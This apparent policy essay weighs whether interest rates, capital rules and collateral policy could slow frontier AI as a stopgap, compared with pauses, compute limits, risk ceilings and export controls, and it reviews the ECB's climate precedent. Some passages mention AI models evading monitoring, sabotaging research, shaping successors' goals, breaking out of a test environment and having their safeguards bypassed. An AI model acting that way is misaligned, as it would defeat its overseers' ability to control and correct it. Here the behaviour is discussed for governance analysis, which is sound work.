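Some safety work takes a fixed number of people a certain number of months. Engineers have to secure data centres, evaluators have to learn how to test new abilities, and governments have to hire staff and write rules. These people get more done if the dangerous model arrives later. Other safety work depends on compute. For example, researchers train models with deliberate flaws to see whether a monitoring method can find the flaws.

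In an invented example, a developer needs 1,000 units of compute for the work that leads to a dangerous model, and it uses 50 units a month on that work. For every 20 units it uses on capability, it uses one on safety research. Its security team completes two upgrades a month. A brake cuts the 50 units a month to 40.

| | No brake | Brake | Brake, with a smaller share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
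| Months until the dangerous model | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Security upgrades completed | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Compute used for safety research | 50 | 50 | 40 |

The brake gives the security team ten more upgrades. Safety researchers use the same total compute, because they get less each month but have more months. Their total falls only if the developer also cuts their share of compute, which drops to one unit for every 25 in the last column.

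The example assumes that compute alone determines when the dangerous model arrives. If new ideas matter more, the brake might delay the model by only one month. The developer would then use 42 units instead of 50 on safety research before the model arrived, and the security team would gain only two upgrades. A brake therefore works best for safety when compute is what limits capability.

Extra time is also more useful for some problems than for others. Researchers can study how to secure model weights today, but they may be unable to study the behaviour of a new kind of model until it exists. For that work, six months between training and release help more than six months before training begins, and policymakers cannot use an interest rate to choose which delay they get.

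These effects are tiny for a small rate rise. On the earlier assumptions, an extra percentage point on the policy rate delays the frontier by about four days. Over 20 months, that gives the security team 0.7 percent more time, so cutting the team by 1 percent would cancel the gain.

The injury study gives a rough idea of how large a cut to expect. Suppose a company's debt equals 30 percent of its assets and the interest rate on all of it rises by one percentage point. The extra interest costs 0.3 percent of assets a year, about a fiftieth of the standard deviation of cash flow in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample. By their estimates, injuries would rise by about 0.2 percent. This suggests that the harm from a small rate rise may be as slight as the benefit, though injuries are not the same as safety budgets.

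A credit collapse could both help and harm safety substantially. It might delay the frontier by a year, long enough for a legislature to pass a law and an agency to begin enforcing it. But it could also remove far more cash than did the events Cohn and Wardlaw studied, and a developer close to bankruptcy might dismiss most of its safety staff. Legislators might also lose interest if AI appeared to have stalled.

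### Changing who leads

Costlier capital slows some developers more than others. In the earlier hypothetical case, the yearly cost of chips rose by 9.4 percent for a weak borrower and 0.9 percent for a strong one. Under the same assumptions as before about compute growth and demand for chips, these increases delay the weak borrower by about 24 days and the strong one by about two, so the strong borrower gains about three weeks on its rival.

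Costlier capital helps safety if the company that can borrow more easily is also the more careful one and uses its lead for testing. It harms safety if the careful company is a specialist developer that depends on outside money and its rival has a profitable advertising business. Anyone who proposes the tool should therefore rank the leading developers by caution and by dependence on borrowing before estimating its effect.

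Foreign rivals raise a similar problem. US interest rates affect borrowers around the world, but they have less effect on a developer that gets its money from its own government or domestic banks. Suppose a careful American company is six months ahead of a foreign rival and wants to spend four of those months testing a model. If costlier capital delays the American company by three months and doesn't delay its rival, the lead shrinks to three months, and the company can't finish the tests before the rival catches up.

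On the other hand, costlier capital may discourage new companies from entering frontier AI development. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and found that additional teams can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. A regulator would also find it easier to supervise four frontier developers than twelve. But a government that relied on this effect would give the remaining companies more power, which they could use to resist regulation.

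#### Progress that builds up during a squeeze

A shortage of money can also delay progress without preventing it. Researchers may keep finding better training methods in small experiments while nobody can afford to use them in a large training run. When funding is available again, a developer can apply all of them at once.

Suppose researchers find methods during a one-year squeeze that double what each unit of training compute achieves. When lending resumes, a developer's next large run uses four times the compute of its last one. Together, the methods and the extra compute make the run eight times as effective. At the pace assumed earlier, with compute doubling every six months and algorithms improving threefold a year, developers would normally take about ten months to make that gain and would release several models along the way. Evaluators could have found problems in those models before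 the problems became severe. If the advances themselves are hazardous, one large jump may be worse than several small ones.

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have less compute for experiments, so fewer unused methods would build up during a severe squeeze. Chip supply would also slow the rebound, since factories can't produce a year's missing chips in a month.

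The best sign of a build-up would be small models that kept improving quickly while the largest ones did not. An evaluator would need access to unpublished experiments to see this pattern, because companies keep their most valuable methods secret.

### Signs to watch

A government that used a financial tool could check for these effects without waiting for an accident. It would need figures from before the tool took effect and would have to consider ordinary explanations for any change.

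| Sign | What would cause concern | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staffing | Safety teams shrink faster than the rest of the company | Staff move to product teams and continue the same work |
| Safety share of compute | Safety research loses compute faster than capability research does | Cheaper methods give the same results |
| Testing time before release | Outside evaluators get fewer days with each new model | Automated tests work faster |
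| Cancelled projects | Developers drop long-term safety research and keep near-term products | The research was failing |
| Gap between developers | A careful company loses ground to less careful ones | The careful company made a technical mistake |
| Size of each advance | Fewer models appear, with larger jumps between them | Companies keep intermediate models for internal use |

Ratios are more informative than totals. If a developer grows from 2,000 to 4,000 people and its safety staff grows from 200 to 240, the safety team's share of the company falls from 10 to 6 percent. Because developers could relabel work, an outsider should define these ratios and check a sample of the records.

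A researcher could adapt Cohn and Wardlaw's credit-crunch test to separate the effect of financing from other changes. The researcher would compare developers that have large debts due in the next year with developers that don't, before and after a rate rise. If testing time fell only in the first group, financing would be the likely cause. With so few frontier developers, one unusual company could account for the whole result, so the researcher should also ask each company that cut testing time why it did so.

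Staffing and testing time deserve the most attention because they can change before any harm occurs. In Cohn and Wardlaw's data, injuries were still elevated two years after debt rose. A government that tracked only the number of AI incidents might not learn that its policy had backfired until developers had released several new models.

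## Comparing financial tools with rules aimed at AI itself

When a government raises the cost of capital, developers decide what to cut, whereas a targeted AI rule lets the government decide. It can limit compute for frontier training without restricting a hospital's booking system that runs in the same data center.

A targeted rule can also treat careful developers better than careless ones. If a developer finds that one of its models has tried to evade monitoring, a regulator could require it to withdraw the model and let it resume work once it has fixed the problem. An interest rate is the same whether or not the developer withdraws the model.

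A regulator can also write a rule that has no effect until AI systems reach a certain level of ability and then becomes strict. A higher interest rate slows work on today's models as well, and developers may have made up the lost time before dangerous models arrive. But a regulator can only apply such a rule if somebody can see what is happening inside the companies developing AI.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

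After the July letter from AI company employees, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, spent most of a week working out what the US government could require. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group published in August 2026, sets out four options for reducing existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The group would start with the simplest option. It is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

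The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, and auditors would check that none of it was used to train or improve models. Companies would keep earning money, but safety research that needs compute would stop too. A company could undermine the pause by stockpiling training data for later, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

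The government could instead require AI companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would have to classify every large use of compute. A company could cheat by having a friendly customer generate training data with the company's model and send it back, so the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

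The safety share is harder to enforce because much research improves both safety and capability. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to protect them, which would make the experiments less relevant to real products. For this reason, the group would start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

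The government could instead require companies to use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would have little effect if AI was improving slowly, but a large one if AI was rapidly speeding up its own development. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape the goals of its successor. Auditors would have to inspect each model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. Every exemption would create a loophole, because a company could describe AI research as product testing or monitoring.

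The last option is a risk ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk in advance, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A developer could move faster by becoming safer, for instance with a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system in principle but the hardest to run well. A company could evade the limit by persuading the assessors that its models were safe, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Outsiders would struggle to prove bias in either case.

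A 1 percent monthly risk is far higher than other industries accept. US aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The proposed ceiling is so high because the group thinks the alternative is worse and that a stricter American limit might let China take the lead. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, so American rules alone could gain roughly a year. On the earlier assumptions, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would gain about four days.

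#### Limiting the size of training runs

Limiting the compute used in any one training run requires less judgement about what researchers are doing, but the government has to know where the chips are. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system in which governments move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new ones from the factory. This is easier while a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and most of those chips are in large data centres.

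A developer could evade the limit with smuggled chips, or by spreading one training run across many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit, and they may improve much faster than the threefold a year assumed earlier. Barnett cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year. At the top rate, a model that needs 3,600 units of compute today would need one unit in two years. Barnett considers this progress almost impossible to reverse and would also restrict some AI research.

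### Gan's model of a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government that adopted a risk ceiling would probably also want to limit the delay, so that a foreign rival could not overtake its companies. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies when it can promise both. The model has a developer that divides a growing supply of compute between serving customers, improving capability and doing safety research. The danger in each month is:

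hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State and step hazard correspond to Bostrom's state risk and step risk. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. The government must choose its rule before it knows how much knowledge a month of safety research produces.

The main inputs come from an example by the AI Futures Project. In it, going at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Regulation lowers that chance to 40 percent. The example also has three frontier companies and a country that can tolerate a 12-month delay. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause causes the fall from 75 to 40 percent, and calculates from this that a month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later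 hazard.

Without safety knowledge, the last model in this scenario would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together about 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), the government could not keep both promises under any policy.

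Gan also finds a policy that does keep them. The developer puts all its compute into safety research for the first year, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the original capability research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

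Customers would get no AI services at all for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13 percent because services after that date are worth so much more. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version would reduce the loss to 4.1 percent and leave the same 8 percent risk.

Gan stresses that these numbers follow from judgements, and nobody has measured the quantities behind them. The 75 percent is far above the medians of 5 to 10 percent that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. The productivity of safety research is derived from the AI Futures Project's belief that regulation would nearly halve the danger. The result isn't evidence that safety research works, because the model assumes that it does. The more useful finding is that the length of the delay depends heavily on that productivity. At half the assumed value, the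 version of the ceiling that Gan simulates would delay AI by 25 months instead of 12.

If safety research produced nothing, slowing AI development could increase the danger, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems. In Gan's scenario, the minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring older models for research would raise it by 16.8. Gan does not model financial tools, but a higher interest rate also slows development, and unlike the minimum shares, it does not require anyone to do more safety research.

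### Speed limits and safety buffers

A regulator usually knows less about a new technology than the company developing it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove that, in their model, an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. This limit caps how far the company can scale up in each period, and the cap changes as the regulator learns more. The company in the model is more willing than society to gamble, so if it goes slower than the cap, it has probably learned something that should worry society too. Any rule that matches this guarantee must let the company go up to the cap without a penalty. Some of these rules also penalise the company for stopping short of the cap, but the regulator would later have a reason to drop that penalty. At least where a regulator can enforce a cap, the result favours one over a general charge such as costlier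 capital, which penalises progress at every level. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap and how to monitor compliance.

Another proposal borrows the design of bank capital rules and applies it to AI developers directly. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026), each model that a developer uses internally gets a score:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40. If the developer cut the model off from most other systems and its reach fell to 0.1, the score would fall to 8. A higher score would require more testing, more independent audits and tighter isolation, much as a riskier loan requires more shareholders' money. Requirements would also rise across the industry when capabilities were advancing unusually fast. Because the rule applies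 to the developer and not its lender, the developer could not escape it by selling bonds.

It could still manipulate the score. Banks lowered their risk weights by choosing favourable assumptions, until regulators barred them from using their own calculations to reduce risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. Mehta would similarly give auditors standard tables for autonomy and reach. The comparison with banking fails in other ways. AI capability has no balance sheet that an accountant can check, and a surge can be over in weeks. During a panic, a central bank can also lend to banks whose capital proves too small, but no institution could do anything comparable about an AI system that had escaped control.

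### How far AI law lags in December 2026

Most of these rules do not exist anywhere. The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). But Mehta points out that the EU's rules largely do not cover systems a company builds only for its own use. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July were unreleased.

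In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires them to get permission to train or release a model. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, so it might not cover a capable model trained with less compute.

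OpenAI proposed in June that Congress copy the state laws and then override them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that if Congress did this before a federal system was ready, the country could temporarily have neither the state laws nor a working federal system. Under OpenAI's plan, a federal agency would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and the company could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. Anthropic's rival plan would let the government block a release. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves, so it could take years to make either plan work after Congress passed it.

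For now, federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), and in December they agreed to dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

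The government's access to models before release is formally voluntary. An executive order in June called for a framework for reviewing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing, which Just Security argues the president could not have imposed without legislation. In practice, companies have waited for approval. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 in June. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers can't easily plan for unpublished requirements, and outsiders can't judge whether those requirements improve safety.

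Some legislators want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

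The US government has already acted against particular AI models without a new law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), researchers had reportedly found that users could get past the models' safeguards to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

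The order applied to one company's most advanced models, but it affected users worldwide. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls the arrangement part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the department removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

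The government imposed, narrowed and lifted a targeted rule in 18 days, much less than the usual gap between Fed meetings. This weakens the argument that only financial tools are available quickly. However, the rule's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown, the department had for years held that using software remotely is not an export, and a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that the government also did not publish the order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy as volatile and damaging to international AI governance.

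Export controls also cover only part of the problem. The order restricted who could use two finished models, but it did not limit how much compute Anthropic could use to train the next one.

### Scoring the tools

The table rates each tool as good, fair or poor for a US policymaker who wants to reduce capability risk. Reach is how much the tool could change what American frontier developers do. Precision is how well it separates dangerous work from everything else. A tool rated good on side effects does little other damage. Speed is how soon the government could start using the tool under the law as of December 2026, and reversibility is how easily it could undo the effects.

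The policy rate scores poorly on reach because it affects every developer only slightly. Its reversibility is only fair because the Fed can lower the rate again within weeks but can't undo lost jobs or a credit collapse. The risk weight doesn't apply to most of the money that pays for data centres, and when banks are short of capital it can displace harmless borrowers. The disclosure rating is the least certain because the best evidence comes from mines.

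The AI Futures Project's options may also take longer to adopt than the group suggests. It thinks the government could impose a basic version with almost no preparation. That may be true of the practical work, but a mandatory rule would probably need an act of Congress, and a risk ceiling would need assessors and methods that do not yet exist. The ratings for these untested options assume competent auditors, whereas those for the policy rate and export controls reflect how governments have used them.

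The ratings shouldn't be added up, because a tool that is fast and easy to reverse is still of little use if it barely changes what developers do.

| Tool | Reach | Precision | Side effects | Speed | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rate | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Higher risk weight on data-centre loans | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Safety disclosure to investors | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
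| Export control on a named model | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Limit on training compute | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Pause on frontier development | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Minimum compute shares | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Older models for AI research | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| Risk ceiling | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Good |

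## Deciding whether to use a financial tool while AI rules lag

Most tools that could substantially slow frontier AI need laws that Congress has not passed. The Fed could change its interest rate within days, but this would barely affect frontier AI. A policymaker therefore has to judge how much a weak tool would help in the meantime, and whether using it would make a stronger one more or less likely.

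### The case for acting now

Waiting for AI rules adds risk. Under the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a law that takes two years to pass and enforce could arrive after AI can fully automate software engineering. If we use the earlier invented hazard of 0.005 a month, two years of waiting add 0.12 to the total hazard. A stopgap that cut the monthly hazard by only 2 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points.

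A central bank that raises its rate too far can also lower it again, and most people who lose their jobs in a mild slowdown eventually find others, but nobody could undo a permanent loss of control over AI. An official who expects to be wrong some of the time therefore has reason to prefer the risk of raising the rate too far.

Defenders of a stopgap can concede that the tool is a poor one, because in the earlier algebra a government that gives AI safety any weight should set its interest rate at least slightly above the level that suits inflation. They can also cite Jeremy Stein's point that a higher rate affects even unsupervised lenders. A critic who recommends doing nothing has to show that the tool does not reduce the danger on average, that its side effects outweigh the benefit of even light use, or that using it has political consequences that the algebra leaves out.

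The same urgency led people to propose financial tools for climate change. GlobalCapital's *Green capital relief is a blunt tool for stopping climate change* opposed lower capital requirements for green loans because mixing bank safety with climate policy could undermine both. But it conceded that it was hard to oppose the idea too strongly while governments neglected better options.

### Brainard's argument for using several tools

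A weak tool can be worth using even when its effects are uncertain. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that when effects are uncertain, the best policy generally uses every available tool, even for a single target. If a government knew exactly what each tool did, it would need only one tool for that target. Using several tools under uncertainty is like spreading savings across several investments, because the errors partly cancel out.

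In an invented example, a government wants to close a safety gap of 1. Each unit of a targeted AI rule closes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each unit of a financial tool closes 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The errors of the two tools are unrelated. If the government uses x units of the rule and z units of the financial tool, then:

expected squared miss = (1 − x − 0.2z)² + 0.25x² + 0.16z²

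The first term is the squared miss if both tools perform as expected. The other two terms come from uncertainty and grow as the government uses each tool more heavily.

| Tools available | Best use of the rule | Best use of the financial tool | Expected squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – | 1.00 |
| Financial tool alone | – | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Rule alone | 0.80 | – | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

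One unit of the rule would close the whole gap on average, but the government does best with 0.8 units. This is Brainard's better-known result, that policymakers should use a tool cautiously when they are uncertain about its effect. The former Fed chair Jerome Powell, whom the Banque de France quotes, compared this caution to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is uncertain.

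The financial tool is worth using even though it may backfire. If its effects follow a normal distribution, using it widens the gap about 31 percent of the time but still lowers the expected squared miss from 1 to 0.80. Someone defending the tool therefore doesn't have to prove that it would always help.

The example so far ignores harm to other borrowers. If that harm adds 0.2z² to the total loss, the best use of the financial tool alone falls from 1 unit to 0.5, and it lowers the loss only to 0.90. Once the rule is also available, the best use falls to 0.11 units, and keeping the financial tool reduces the loss by just 0.004. Use of the financial tool should therefore fall by almost four-fifths when a targeted rule arrives, and even a small administrative cost would justify dropping the tool altogether.

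If the financial tool's average effect is zero, the government should not use it, because using it adds uncertainty and harmful side effects without narrowing the gap. If the average effect is negative, the government should make capital cheaper instead, provided the side effects are acceptable. A weak positive effect therefore damages the case for a financial tool less than the possibility that costlier capital could make developers less safe, for example by leading them to cut testing.

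The benefit of combining tools also depends on their errors being unrelated. A compute limit and a higher interest rate both work by restricting compute, so both would work less well than expected if better algorithms made compute less important. Even without side costs, if the effects of the two tools had a correlation of 0.25, the best amount of the financial tool to use alongside the rule would be zero. A disclosure rule might combine better with a compute limit, because it works through investors, customers and courts.

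### The theory of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting all the others may no longer be the best policy. For AI, the unmet condition is that developers pay for the risk they impose on others. Critics of a stopgap often appeal to a general principle, such as that interest rates are for inflation and capital requirements are for bank safety, but following such a principle may not be the best policy while that condition is unmet.

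Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives a numerical example of an economy with three goods. If the government taxes none of them, buyers make the best use of what the economy can produce. If there is a 10 percent tax on one good that the government cannot remove, people buy too little of that good and too much of the other two. The best tax on a second good is then 4.6 percent, because it sends some buyers back to the first. If the tax on the first good is 100 percent, the best tax on the second is 26 percent. Similarly, the charge on data-centre loans calculated earlier was worthwhile only because developers did not already pay for the harm.

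The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers should follow the usual rules if they do not know in which direction to depart from them. Lipsey answers that Ng's own assumptions favour leaving current policy alone, whatever it is. Suppose the policy rate is two steps from its best level, nobody knows in which direction, and the harm is the square of the distance. A step in the right direction reduces the harm from 4 to 1, while a step in the wrong direction raises it to 9. Choosing a direction by tossing a coin would therefore increase the harm by 1 on average.

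Lipsey does not treat this as a general argument for the status quo, because harm may not follow such a simple curve. Without that assumption, there is no general presumption in favour of any policy. Critics who object that a stopgap uses the rate for something new, and defenders who point out that the ideal rule is missing, therefore both still need evidence about the particular tool.

### Central banks with many tools

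Braun and Downey (2020) point out in *Against Amnesia* that no central bank has ever had just one tool. They compare a central bank to a Swiss army knife, with several tools that a democratic government could use for different goals. They argue that Tinbergen's rule gave central banks a seemingly irrefutable mathematical reason to pursue only price stability, because a bank with only one tool, which it needs for price stability, seems unable to pursue any other goal.

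Much of their evidence is historical. Supporters of founding the Fed wanted to stop bank runs, supply farmers with credit or weaken the big financial trusts, and price stability played no part in the debate. In 1944, Canada's central bank provided the capital for a development bank that later approved 65,000 loans to 48,000 businesses. The businesses repaid well over 90 percent of the loans. In the 2008 crisis, the Fed lent dollars to foreign central banks, in six cases without limit.

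This history is a good reason not to assume that a central bank has only one tool, but it doesn't refute Tinbergen's rule. Braun and Downey describe the rule as requiring a dedicated tool for each target, which is stricter than Tinbergen's condition that the tools be independent. Under the rule, a central bank with six independent tools can have six targets. Someone who wants to add AI safety as a target still has to name a tool for it and check that this tool is independent of the others and strong enough.

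Braun and Downey also want elected governments to choose a central bank's goals, because they think no monetary policy is technically best. They object that central banks already choose tools and goals in emergencies with little accountability. Their argument supports a legislature giving its central bank an AI safety goal, but it gives much less support to a central bank adopting that goal on its own because the legislature has not acted.

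### The case against a stopgap

Adding AI safety to a central bank's goals makes its performance harder to judge. Suppose the Fed kept interest rates higher partly to slow AI, and inflation later fell to 1 percent. The Fed could call this a forecasting error or a consequence it had accepted to make AI safer, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was true. It could publish the rate it would have chosen for inflation and employment alone, to show how much it had added for AI. But its officials already disagree about the right rate for those two goals, so people could dispute this figure too.

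Businesses and workers set prices and wages partly based on the inflation they expect. When they trust the central bank's target, a jump in energy prices is less likely to lead to lasting inflation. A rate increase to slow AI would not raise inflation by itself, but it would set a precedent. A later government that wanted to win a race with China could ask the Fed for cheaper borrowing to speed AI up. The Fed would find it harder to refuse after accepting AI policy as a reason to change its rate.

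Legislators might also feel less pressure to act if they thought a central bank was already dealing with AI, and even a small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit. The earlier estimates were that a one-point rate rise would gain four days and American rules aimed at AI would gain a year. On those estimates, the rise would lose more time on average than it gained if it reduced the chance of getting the rules by more than 1.1 percentage points (4 ÷ 365). Nobody knows the size of this effect, or even its direction, because a stopgap could also draw attention to the problem, and a capital requirement could make a later law more credible by protecting banks from its effects.

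The costs of a financial tool also fall on people with no connection to AI. Unlike a legislature, a central bank cannot compensate home buyers or small businesses when it imposes a cost on them, and they cannot vote against the officials responsible.

The arguments about accountability and credibility apply mainly to the policy rate. A temporary reporting requirement for AI developers, for example, would not confuse anyone about inflation or raise costs for home buyers.

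### The climate precedent

Central banks faced a similar choice over climate change. Most economists preferred a carbon price, but many governments were slow to adopt an adequate one, and campaigners asked central banks to act in the meantime. The European Central Bank (ECB) adjusted some of its tools, while the Fed refused to do so.

#### The ECB's bond purchases

The ECB began buying corporate bonds in 2016 to raise inflation, which was below its target. From October 2022 it tilted these purchases towards companies with better climate scores, based on their past emissions, their plans to cut emissions and the quality of their reporting. The ECB said the total amount it bought still depended only on monetary policy.

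The legal basis came from the European treaties, as Aubrechtová, Heinle and colleagues at the ECB explain in *Enhancing Climate Resilience of Monetary Policy Implementation in the Euro Area*. The ECB must put price stability first, and must also support the EU's general economic policies where this doesn't endanger price stability. These include climate policy, and a 2021 law committed the EU to climate neutrality by 2050. The ECB may only support policies that others have made. If two ways of buying bonds serve price stability equally well, it must choose the one that better supports those policies.

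The tilt was consistent with Tinbergen's rule because the ECB used the total amount of its purchases for inflation and the mix of companies for climate. Before it began, ECB staff estimated the effect of a simplified version that cut the average emission intensity of purchases by about 30 percent. They found that borrowing costs would rise by about 0.15 percentage points for energy companies and fall by nearly as much for technology companies, so the average would hardly change. The two tools were clearly independent, but the one for climate was weak. On the earlier assumptions, adding 0.15 points to the cost of all of an AI developer's funding would delay the frontier by less than a day and a half. The estimated fall in technology companies' borrowing costs would also work against anyone trying to slow AI.

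The ECB was no longer adding to its bond holdings, so it could tilt only the purchases that replaced maturing bonds. Natixis, a French investment bank, put these at about €30 billion a year, compared with holdings of almost €345 billion. The ECB strengthened the tilt in February 2023, but in July it stopped replacing bonds under its main programme, and it ended the remaining purchases in its pandemic programme at the end of 2024. It lost its climate tool because inflation had risen far above target and monetary policy required smaller bond holdings.

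The average carbon intensity of the ECB's corporate bonds fell 38 percent between 2021 and 2024, from 266 to 165 tonnes per €1 million, according to ESG Today's *ECB Sets Goal to Reduce Emissions of €331 Billion Corporate Bond Portfolio*. The ECB (2025) attributed only about a quarter of the reduction to the tilt. Most of the rest came from companies that cut their own emissions.

Even that quarter overstates what the tilt achieved for the climate, because it measures which bonds the ECB holds. If another investor bought the bonds the ECB didn't buy, a polluter could carry on as before at a slightly higher cost. The ECB reported that emissions linked to its wider portfolios fell again in 2025, mainly because the portfolios shrank by 13 percent. An AI version of the policy would need to measure what developers did, because a central bank could make its own portfolio look safer without any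 developer changing its behavior.

#### Collateral rules

The ECB later turned to collateral, the assets that banks pledge when they borrow from it. It always lends less than a pledged asset is worth, in case it has to sell the asset. Since 15 June 2026 it has made a further deduction for corporate bonds whose value could fall in the transition away from fossil fuels. These bonds make up less than 2 percent of the collateral that banks pledge. In July the ECB (2026) announced that it would cap the deduction at 5 percent and extend it to loans to companies, no earlier than the end of 2027.

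In *Climate related risks and the future of collateral frameworks*, Serrano Rodriguez works through an example of the largest possible climate deduction. A bank pledges a €25,000 loan, and the standard deduction of 27 percent leaves €18,250. The climate deduction takes off 5 percent of that, so the bank can borrow €17,337.50, which is €912.50 less. If the bank had to replace that €912.50 at an extra cost of half a percentage point, it would pay about €4.60 more a year, less than 0.02 percent of the loan. A bank with plenty of other collateral might not notice the deduction.

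The extension still matters because loans of this broad type account for as much as 30 percent of pledged collateral. Green Central Banking's *ECB expands its climate factor to shield the EU from climate-related shocks* (2026) reported that campaigners welcomed the extension, although some criticised the delay and the ECB's failure to exclude the most polluting assets. The Bank of England went further on one point, announcing that from 31 October it would refuse bonds from companies that mine coal for power stations, though corporate bonds make up less than 1 percent of its collateral.

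The ECB says it aims to protect itself from losses, an ordinary goal for a lender. Any effect on emissions would be a by-product. A central bank could treat AI the same way, by lending less against data-centre loans because a fall in demand for AI could make those loans hard to sell. It would need evidence about the value of the loans, but not a theory of how its policy made AI safer.

#### The Fed's refusal

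In a speech in Stockholm in January 2023, Powell said the Fed would not become a "climate policymaker" and that, without explicit legislation, it would be wrong to use monetary policy or bank supervision to promote a greener economy. The Fed did examine how climate change could cause losses at banks, and ran a trial exercise with the six largest in 2023. But in January 2025 it left an international network of central banks concerned with climate, and that October it and other US regulators cancelled their guidance to large banks on managing climate risks.

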